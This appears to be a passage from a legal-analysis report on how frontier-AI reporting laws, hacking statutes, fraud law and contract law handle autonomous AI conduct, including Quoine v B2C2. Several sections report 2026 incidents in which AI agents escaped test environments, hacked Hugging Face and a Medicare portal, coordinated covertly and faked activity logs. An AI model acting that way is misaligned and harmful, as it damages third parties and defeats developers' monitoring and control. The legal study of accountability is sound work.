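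The code has its own as-if test. It tells companies to consider a model's tendency towards "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. Because the test is about reasonable regard, it largely avoids the question of what the imaginary person intended.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model escaped a test.

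Tom's Hardware reports that developers would have 15 days to tell the department about unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They would also have to report any "loss-of-control scenario" and any model that sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction or conceals a capability from monitoring. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains that in a loss-of-control scenario, a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend.

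So the bill does contain a test of intention, but it applies to the developer. A developer's intention is easier to prove than a model's, since companies leave emails and design documents. The test could also cover a great deal, depending on what counts as "risky", because developers don't specifically intend most of what their models do. If a developer deliberately builds a model to cause harm, the harm does not count as a loss of control. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may act, what they may shut off and when.

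Another bill, in the U.S. Senate, defines "scheming behavior" as an AI system's behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators". A company could make the same argument about "to deceive" as about California's "to subvert", and much the same answer would apply.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Company size | Large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York from 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
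| New York's first version | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or certain copies costing over $5 million | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | No fixed figure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue of at least $500 million | At least 10 deaths, or $100 million in economic damage |

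### What escapes

The most obvious gap in the state laws is that they do not cover dangerous models that are too small to meet the threshold. The "copies" in New York's first version were made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can keep much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The amended act no longer mentions distillation, so it does not cover such a model if the model's own training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

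Conduct can also fall outside the as-if clause because a human supervised it. If an employee was watching the shipping company's agent but approved its emails without reading them, the developer could argue that there was human oversight. Opponents would reply that it wasn't "meaningful", a word SB 53 doesn't define. Tesla benefited from a similar argument about its drivers. The argument would help the developer less here, because SB 53 also covers a model that evades control, whether or not anybody was watching.

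It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. If an agent stole three dollars from each of 400 million accounts over a year, it would take $1.2 billion in total, but a developer could describe this as 400 million small thefts. The act also does not count any loss in the value of shares, however large.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The research group IAPS, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, also thought the hack probably fell below the thresholds. On this view, the harm was too small to require a report,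 and whether the agents had minds was irrelevant.

The second half of that seems right, since nobody appears to have argued that the agents couldn't deceive or evade anyone. But the kind of harm mattered as well as the amount. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person is injured, but damage to property counts only above $1 billion. A break-in at a software company may be very serious without injuring anybody or costing nearly that much.

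The clause on deceptive techniques requires no harm. According to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR found that some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks like a deceptive technique against the developer. SB 53 exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not designed to produce false logs.

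The remaining condition is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The figures of 50 people and $1 billion apply again here, but a risk of harm on that scale is enough. Agents that hide their actions while attacking a real company are reasonable evidence of such a risk, so there is a fair case that OpenAI had to report the incident. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, but in September his office still said that the act was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

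OpenAI saw timing as part of the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August the company asked the state to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed covering "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That wording contains no minimum level of harm and no reference to intention.

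Legislators had already written a clause that would probably have covered the hack. The first version of New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause, and its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the hack. A request to pass a test is hardly a request to break into another company, though OpenAI could have argued that it asked the agents to pass a test and that hacking Hugging Face was a way of doing so.

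California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack, so OpenAI still faces some scrutiny. Changing the reporting rule may take longer. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, advise the state to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. SB 53 provides for an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, which must cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. OpenAI already met the last of these, and the review need not cover what counts as a critical safety incident.

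## Computer crime when an AI agent breaks in

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53 is separate from whether anyone committed a crime. Hacking laws predate AI agents by decades and generally depend on what someone intended or knew. In 2026, agents run by two American companies broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, an act for which a person could expect to be prosecuted.

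### The intrusions of 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and was running them in a closed environment with a single link to the outside world. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models found a way out on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction.

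On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. METR later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on an unapproved message board and about 700 of them had carried it out, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models (Virtualization Review, 2026).

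Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a "misconfiguration" had left some of the test environments online. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

The Australian case came earlier and began when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, not as a hacking test. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, which runs the portal. The agent had read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had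 reached patient records.

OpenAI had documented this incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of that notice inadequate. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the breach as a warning of something worse, "a hostile act committed with nobody having made the decision".

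### Access and authorisation

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most general offence is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In practice, any computer connected to the internet is "protected".

Access is probably the easiest element to prove. Nobody at OpenAI typed the commands that got into Hugging Face, but courts have not required that a person type them. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread by itself through university, government and military computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he had given the program no further directions. By the same reasoning, a company that starts an agent on its own machines may have "accessed" whatever the agent reaches.

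Authorisation depends on the owner of the computer, so neither the agent's state of mind nor the company's affects it. Hugging Face had given no permission. The civil case *Amazon v. Perplexity* shows that permission from someone other than the owner may not be enough. Perplexity's AI browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords, and according to Amazon it continued after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The court thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

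Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) presents it as somewhat reassuring that the judge applied the ordinary rules on computer access and did not treat the agent's conduct as a gap in the law. But Perplexity had the knowledge the law requires because Amazon had warned it, whereas Hugging Face had no chance to warn OpenAI.

### What the company knew and what the agents "knew"

The Justice Department's guidance requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew at the time about the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, identifies this as the main obstacle to a charge. The defendant would have to be OpenAI or one of its employees, so the case would depend on what people at OpenAI knew on 11 July.

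According to the public account, OpenAI knew that its models were attacking targets in a test but did not know that the models had left the test. It did intend some hacking, and criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another. For example, a man who shoots at one person and kills someone else is still a murderer. But OpenAI's intention was lawful, because it was entitled to attack its own test targets. Its position is closer to that of a rifle club that may have been reckless in letting bullets go through the fence but did not intend to hit the neighbours.

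The agents left an environment meant to contain them and, by one account, tried to cover their tracks. An instrumentalist would therefore say they knew they had no permission. That would not help a prosecutor, because an agent cannot be a defendant and the CFAA has no rule that attributes a program's state of mind to its owner.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published reports on the Hugging Face hack would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

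Ohm's exercise is an as-if test that gives each intruder a human mind and also makes each one an employee. Under American federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Seven hundred human hackers could therefore have made OpenAI guilty along with themselves. Software is neither an employee nor, under the Restatement, a legal agent, so its actions do not make OpenAI guilty in this way.

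Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but not that anyone committed the offence. He seems to accept this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

The comparison is also weaker for Anthropic's models. An employee whose boss told him he had no internet access might honestly mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise and not know he was trespassing. But he could not rely on that excuse indefinitely. The Lowy Institute reports that Anthropic's agents kept attacking outside systems for hours after the logs showed that the target was out of bounds. An employee who had broken out of a closed laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did, could hardly use the excuse.

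Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. His opinion is good evidence of how prosecutors are likely to see these cases. Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. This objection is less persuasive, since Congress could write a neutral amendment that makes it an offence to recklessly run any program that breaks into someone else's computer. That wording would cover Morris's program as well as an AI agent.

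### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Cohen and colleagues think the existing Act may be enough. They rely on a clause that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". In their view, a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable model with its safeguards off and even restricted internet access.

It may well have been reckless, but in this clause recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The clause is like a law that covers a burglar who recklessly sets fire to the house he is robbing, but not a man whose bonfire spreads to the house next door.

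The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues offer share a weakness, which is that both involve deliberate acts with unintended effects. Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, but misjudged how much trouble it would cause. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a court accepted that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update did unintended damage, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. The term "damage" could be a further obstacle, because the Act defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a dataset leaves the original unchanged.

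Alston & Bird also raises the possibility of wilful blindness, where a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. In a 2011 decision, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that switched off its monitoring after a warning to avoid finding out more might meet that test, but one that merely failed to read its logs probably would not.

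Alston & Bird distinguishes agents that users direct to hack, agents that act on broad or vague instructions, and agents that act in ways nobody could have anticipated. In the booking agent example, the woman's guilt might depend on her instructions and what she knew. If she tells the agent to break into the hotel's trade website, she is guilty and the agent is only her tool. If she has seen it use other people's passwords before and tells it to get a cheap room by any means, a court would have to decide whether she knowingly took part. If she asks for a cheap room and has no reason to expect trouble, she is innocent.

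When the instructions are vague, Alston & Bird expects the argument to centre on whether the intrusion was foreseeable. But foreseeability is usually a test of negligence, and the CFAA requires more than negligence.

### Whether earlier incidents give a company knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim ignorance. He argued that after a second, third or fourth incident, companies know what their agents can do, so another intrusion would be "at a minimum knowing".

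Kajunju's argument is weaker against the intrusions already described because of when they were discovered. The Medicare breach happened before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI seems to have discovered it only in August, so it could not have learned from it in July. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The argument is stronger against intrusions that began after late July 2026, when everybody in the industry had heard about the Hugging Face breach.

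Even then, a company would know only that its agents sometimes break into computers. That is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, which under the Model Penal Code requires practical certainty. But if one run in a hundred million led to an intrusion, a company that started a billion runs could be practically certain of causing some intrusions, even if it couldn't identify any of the victims in advance.

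Criminal law has been wary of convicting people on this kind of statistical knowledge. A large carmaker is practically certain that people will die in its cars next year, but that doesn't make it guilty of knowingly killing them. The comparison is too favourable to AI companies if they could easily prevent the harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the answer could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). If he is right, that supports an offence of recklessness or negligence more than a finding of knowledge.

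Kajunju's argument could also discourage companies from looking for intrusions. By searching its records, a company gains knowledge that might make the next intrusion a crime. If it never searches, it can plead ignorance unless a prosecutor can prove wilful blindness. Two of Anthropic's three victims might still not know about the break-ins if Anthropic had not searched its records.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does little to settle these questions. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Cohen and colleagues think it adds to the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. But the order does not expand the CFAA, as Alston & Bird points out. Its wording best fits a criminal who sends an agent to hack somebody, and the CFAA already covered that conduct.

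### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Criminal Code and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 have offences close to the American one.

| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | Causing access to restricted data, which includes contributing to it substantially | Causing a computer to perform any function |
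| Mental element | Intention to access the computer, and awareness of the facts that make the access unauthorised | Intention to cause the access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Intention to secure access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
| Where recklessness is enough | For damage that follows an intentional intrusion | For impairment of data, if the person knows that the change to the data is unauthorised | For impairment of a computer or its data, if the person knows that the act is unauthorised |

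All three countries thus accept recklessness about the harm an intruder does, but not about whether there is an intrusion.

Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for the Australian offence. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". His objection would apply even to an agent with a mind exactly like ours, because it would still not be a legal person. The prosecutor would still have to prove intention and knowledge in whoever deployed it, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

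Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies and ordinary practices, so the prosecutor need not find a director who knew about the offence. American federal law has no equivalent rule.

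A case against OpenAI on this basis would begin with its engineers, who are employees and arguably contributed substantially to the breach by running an unrestricted agent with internet access. The prosecutor would then try to show that OpenAI tolerated such conduct. The missing safeguards and the long delay before anyone found the breach would help. A practice of rewarding agents for completing tasks without checking how they did so might also help, if the prosecutor could prove it.

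The obvious defence is that the rule applies to a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", which seems to assume that somebody committed one. If none of the engineers knew and the only intruder was a program, it is hard to say who did. A court might answer that the company itself committed the offence, based on its employees' conduct and the fault shown by its culture. That is a fair reading of a rule meant to cover companies in which no individual is guilty, but prosecutors have seldom used the rule, so little case law supports this reading.

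The Medicare case also presents a difficulty unrelated to minds, because the offence covers only data that an access control system restricts. OpenAI said in its email that its agent had needed no private account or password, so the prosecutor would have to show that some other control protected the files.

A prosecutor would have a harder case under English law. Suppose a laboratory in London tests an agent, which escapes and copies files from a hospital. The conduct element would be easy to prove, because the engineers caused their own computers to perform a function when they started the test. But the Computer Misuse Act also requires that they intended to get access to something, though not on any particular computer, and knew that the access was unauthorised. The engineers intended only to test the agent on their own machines. English law has no general rule that could let corporate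 culture substitute for the missing intent and knowledge, so the guilty mind must still generally be a human's.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, the day after Ohm testified, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Targeted News Service carries the opening of Hawley's press release, which presents the bill as a way to hold operators and developers liable for hacking incidents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the proposed CFAA amendments in more detail.

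An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

In this account of the operator's offence, the recklessness is the agent's. Since recklessness has to be conscious, an operator could argue that its agent disregards nothing consciously, so there was no recklessness for the operator to know about. On that reading, a bill meant to make companies answer for their agents would require the agents themselves to be genuinely reckless, and no operator would ever be guilty.

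A judge could avoid this by reading "recklessly" to cover an agent's act if a person with the same information would have been reckless to do the same thing. The operator would still have to know that the agent was going to behave like that, and after one accident most operators would know only that it might.

Hawley himself seems to attribute the recklessness to people. Roll Call reports that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the hearing, he called agents "a product" and said that those who make a product "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible for significant harm. This version is much easier to apply, because a court could look at what the operator knew about the agent and what permissions the operator gave it. If that is what the senators want, the bill should refer to an operator who recklessly deploys an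 agent and omit the agent's state of mind.

The developer's offence, as 葉 describes it, avoids the problem because it depends on safeguards and on what the developer should have known. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion if it had been in force. OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did so, and it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the closed environment was a reasonable safeguard. A jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to leave even one link to the outside. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not punish OpenAI for what happened in July.

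The drawback of the developer's offence is that the bill would attach criminal penalties to "should have known", which is the language of negligence. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Nearly every leading model can hack to some extent, so in practice a conviction would depend on which safeguards a jury thought reasonable, when experts disagree and the standard changes within months. It is also unclear how the offence would apply to open-weight models, which people run on their own hardware, because a user may have removed good safeguards that the developer installed.

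Ohm would rely more on civil law. He told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices could already be used against AI companies. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents.

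The CFAA already lets victims sue for damage or loss, and Cohen and colleagues see this as a possible route for claims against AI companies. But victims must prove a violation of the Act, including the mental element, and the Act bars suits for negligent software design. Ohm therefore suggested that Congress add a right to sue developers and deployers over attacks by agents. States can act without Congress, and California's AB 316 already prevents defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability on the ground that an AI system acted autonomously.

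### Charges and plans as of December 2026

By early December 2026, no prosecutor in the United States or Australia appears to have charged anyone over the intrusions. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face hack. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised "legal consequences" for the Medicare breach. In November he did not directly say whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

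The Hawley and Murphy bill does not seem to have advanced either. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had already introduced it, but LaCasse reported the next day that they had announced plans to do so. Most other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to start again.

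Australia is further along. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. One recommendation is to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly by adding an offence of failure to prevent harm. A company would be guilty if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

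This offence would not require intention or knowledge in the company or the model, but it would work only if its drafters defined "harmful conduct" by describing the harm directly, for example as entering a computer without its owner's permission. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which a company commits only if somebody connected with it has paid or offered a bribe. If Parliament copied that structure and required the model to have committed a hacking offence, prosecutors would still be unable to prove the case, because a model cannot have the knowledge that the hacking offence requires.

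## Contracts and fraud involving machines

The hacking laws work poorly when a machine does the act, because a machine has no guilty mind. For more than thirty years, English fraud law had the reverse problem when a person tried to defraud a machine, because it had no mind that could be deceived.

### Lying to a machine

The Theft Acts of 1968 and 1978, with later amendments, contained eight offences of getting something "by deception", such as property, services or a bank transfer. According to the Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), a report on reforming these offences, the committee behind the 1968 Act preferred "deception" to the earlier "false pretence" because it drew attention to the effect "on the mind of the person deceived". The committee expected little practical change, but the new word put the victim's beliefs at the centre of the crime, so the prosecution had to satisfy a genuineness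 test about the victim.

A machine could not meet that test. Lawyers cite *Davies v Flackett*, from 1973, for this rule, although the case seems to have left some doubt about whether it held under the Theft Acts. vLex's *The Fraud Act 2006*, an article by a defence lawyer, cites a later case, *Holmes*, for the same rule. Holmes was fighting extradition to Germany in 2004. The Law Gazette reported that he had allegedly used two colleagues' passwords to send more than $15 million from the bank that employed him to an account in Amsterdam. Under that rule, he had obtained the money by deception only if a person, and not just a computer, had believed the payment was genuine.

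People who cheated machines out of goods were usually guilty of theft. Someone who fed a foreign coin into a vending machine, for example, had stolen the chocolate. But a service cannot be stolen, which left a gap in the law. The Law Commission gave the example of someone who pays an internet provider by typing another person's card details into its website, which was not then an offence. A traveller who bought a train ticket from a machine with a stolen card deceived neither the machine nor the ticket inspector, who cares only whether he has a ticket. Yet two people who planned such a thing together could be guilty of conspiracy to defraud. The Law Commission thought the gap would become "increasingly indefensible" as businesses automated.

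The test caused problems even when the victim was human. A shop that accepted a guaranteed payment card was paid even if the card was stolen, so the assistant had no reason to wonder whether it was. The House of Lords held in two cases that the assistant had still been deceived, because an honest assistant who knew the truth would have refused the card. Defence lawyers responded by asking assistants in court whether they had thought about it, a tactic the vLex article's author admits using. If an assistant said she would have accepted the card regardless, the defendant had to be acquitted. Machines therefore exposed an existing weakness in the test, which made a thief's guilt depend on what someone else believed.

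The Law Commission first considered treating machines as if they could be deceived. The forgery law of 1981 offered a precedent, since it treats inducing a machine to respond to a false document as inducing a person to accept it. The Commission abandoned the idea as too artificial and argued that deception was irrelevant. An intruder who takes information from a subscription website avoids paying for it whether he types in a subscriber's password or gets around the password screen. The Commission therefore recommended a new offence of obtaining services dishonestly that would not require deception. Baroness Scotland (2004) presented the government's version to the House of Lords and explained that "a machine has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'".

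Parliament enacted that offence in 2006 and also redefined fraud. A person now commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or to cause somebody a loss. Nobody has to believe it, and the plan doesn't have to work. Under section 2(5), a representation can count as made if it is submitted to "any system or device" designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) use the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They add that it would be artificial to treat this differently from a false statement sent through the post that never reaches a human reader. Although the Law Commission had thought such a clause unnecessary, section 2(5) settled that a person can make a false representation to a machine, and it did so without any theory of machine minds.

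Section 2(5) deals only with who receives a lie. Whoever tells it must still be a person who knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. In 2006 it was reasonable to assume that every lie came from a person. When the booking agent logged in to the hotel's trade website with a travel company's details, it implied that the travel company was making the booking. Under section 2(5), it doesn't matter that only a website received this message. But the woman knew nothing about it, and the agent is not a person, so apparently nobody committed fraud.

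### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law adapted more easily because it mostly depends on how the parties' words and conduct would look to a reasonable observer. In 1964 a man named Thornton drove into an automatic car park in London, where a machine issued him a ticket. According to the judgment on BAILII, "There was not a man in attendance". Lord Denning remarked in 1970 that a customer could swear at the machine, but it would remain unmoved. He held that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying, so the court did not have to decide whether the machine had agreed to anything.

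The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" in section 2 as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or what terms they reached. The definition doesn't mention understanding. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so the law still assumes a human intention, formed earlier and in general terms.

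Under a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a computer program is only an instrument and cannot be an agent. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

The two texts are consistent because they use "agent" for different things. The Restatement's agent is a separate person, who can be sued for exceeding their authority. An electronic agent is an instrument a person uses to act for herself, much like a fax machine that can also select what to send. A program can be an electronic agent because it is such an instrument, and the user, not the program, makes the contract.

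This matters most when the software does something its user didn't want. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an instruction to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. If a human assistant had booked a $2,000-a-night room without authority, and the traveller had given the hotel no reason to think he had it, she would not have to pay, and the hotel could claim against him. With software there is no assistant to sue, and the hotel will argue that she booked the room herself. The 1999 act may not help her much, because it lets an individual undo some of her own mistakes in dealing with another party's electronic agent but has no matching rule for mistakes made by her own. Treating the program as a mindless tool therefore leaves its user more exposed than she would be if the law treated it as an agent that had exceeded its authority.

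### Thirteen trades in one night

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the best-known judgment on automated contracts that go wrong. Quoine ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It also placed about 98 per cent of the standing offers that kept the market active, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so the program stopped placing offers. Someone had also disabled the alert that should have reported the failure.

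The number of remaining offers fell for six days. On 19 April Quoine's system wrongly classed two customers as unable to cover ether they had borrowed, and began buying ether for them at the best price available. The only sellers left included B2C2, a trading firm whose software calculated its prices from other people's offers. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote the software, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it would keep running if there were too few offers to work from. B2C2 sold 309 ether in thirteen trades at about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin, and received about 3,092 bitcoin instead of about 12.

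Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's own terms, which made a completed trade irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this was not part of the contract. Its main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was mistaken about a fundamental term. There are two versions:

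- At common law, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of the mistake.
- In equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, a court may set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably.

Both versions depend on what somebody knew, and at midnight nobody at either firm knew that the trades were happening.

Four of the five judges focused on what the programmer, Boonen, had known. B2C2's software was "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority reasoned back from what it did to what he had known. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended the period to the time of the contract and included the knowledge of anyone running the program, because a firm might discover a mistake later and let its software keep exploiting it.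 They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. They concluded that he had not. He had chosen the price largely to protect B2C2 in freak conditions, had lowered it twice, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at it.

The majority also found that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly. This was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract rather than one of its terms, so it did not make the contract void at common law. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, but it lost a separate argument that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

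### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, thought Quoine should have won. He objected that the majority's question was almost impossible to answer in a mistaken party's favour. For Quoine to win, Boonen would have needed either "prophetic foresight" of that particular night or a belief, when he wrote the code, that every possible trade at his price would be an error. When people bargain in person, courts consider the state of the market at the time. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", saw no reason to ignore it just because the parties had left the work to computers.

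Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. This was easy to answer because Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's as-if test is easier to apply than California's as-if clause on frontier models because the judge knows that the imaginary human should be told the state of the market.

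The majority called this kind of exercise "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through software, knowing that nobody would look at the terms first, and could have bargained for a right of review. This argument has some force, since a trader needs to know whether a completed deal will stand. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that equity can protect innocent third parties, and that nobody had argued that those sales were an obstacle.

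Mance seems to have the better argument for an error of 250 times the market price, because no honest trader would have expected to keep the money. His test would be much less certain at three times the market price, which could result from either a mistake or a panic.

### When the programmer foresaw nothing

Boonen had at least typed the number 10, so a court could ask him why. Suppose instead that a firm trains a trading program on years of market records and rewards it for profit. The program learns to predict, from a certain pattern of dwindling offers on an exchange, that some buyer will soon pay almost anything. Nobody at the firm has noticed this pattern, which appears when an exchange's software is failing. The program then offers ether at 250 times the market price, and a malfunctioning system buys it.

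On the majority's test, the programmer did not know that only a mistaken buyer would accept this offer, because she did not know there would be such an offer. She also did not mean to exploit anyone, so the firm probably keeps the money. Yet its program is much better at exploiting mistakes than Boonen's was. A human trader who had spotted the same failure and named the same price would at least have had to defend his conduct. A rule that requires real knowledge in a human being therefore favours those who understand their own software least.

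The majority might not apply their test to this program, since they confined the test to deterministic software. But they described such software as having two properties, and a program can have one without the other. B2C2's program gave the same output for the same input, and it could not "develop its own responses to varying conditions". A trained neural network that no longer changes and uses no random numbers can have the first property even though nobody wrote its responses. A later court could decide either way on whether the test applies to such a network.

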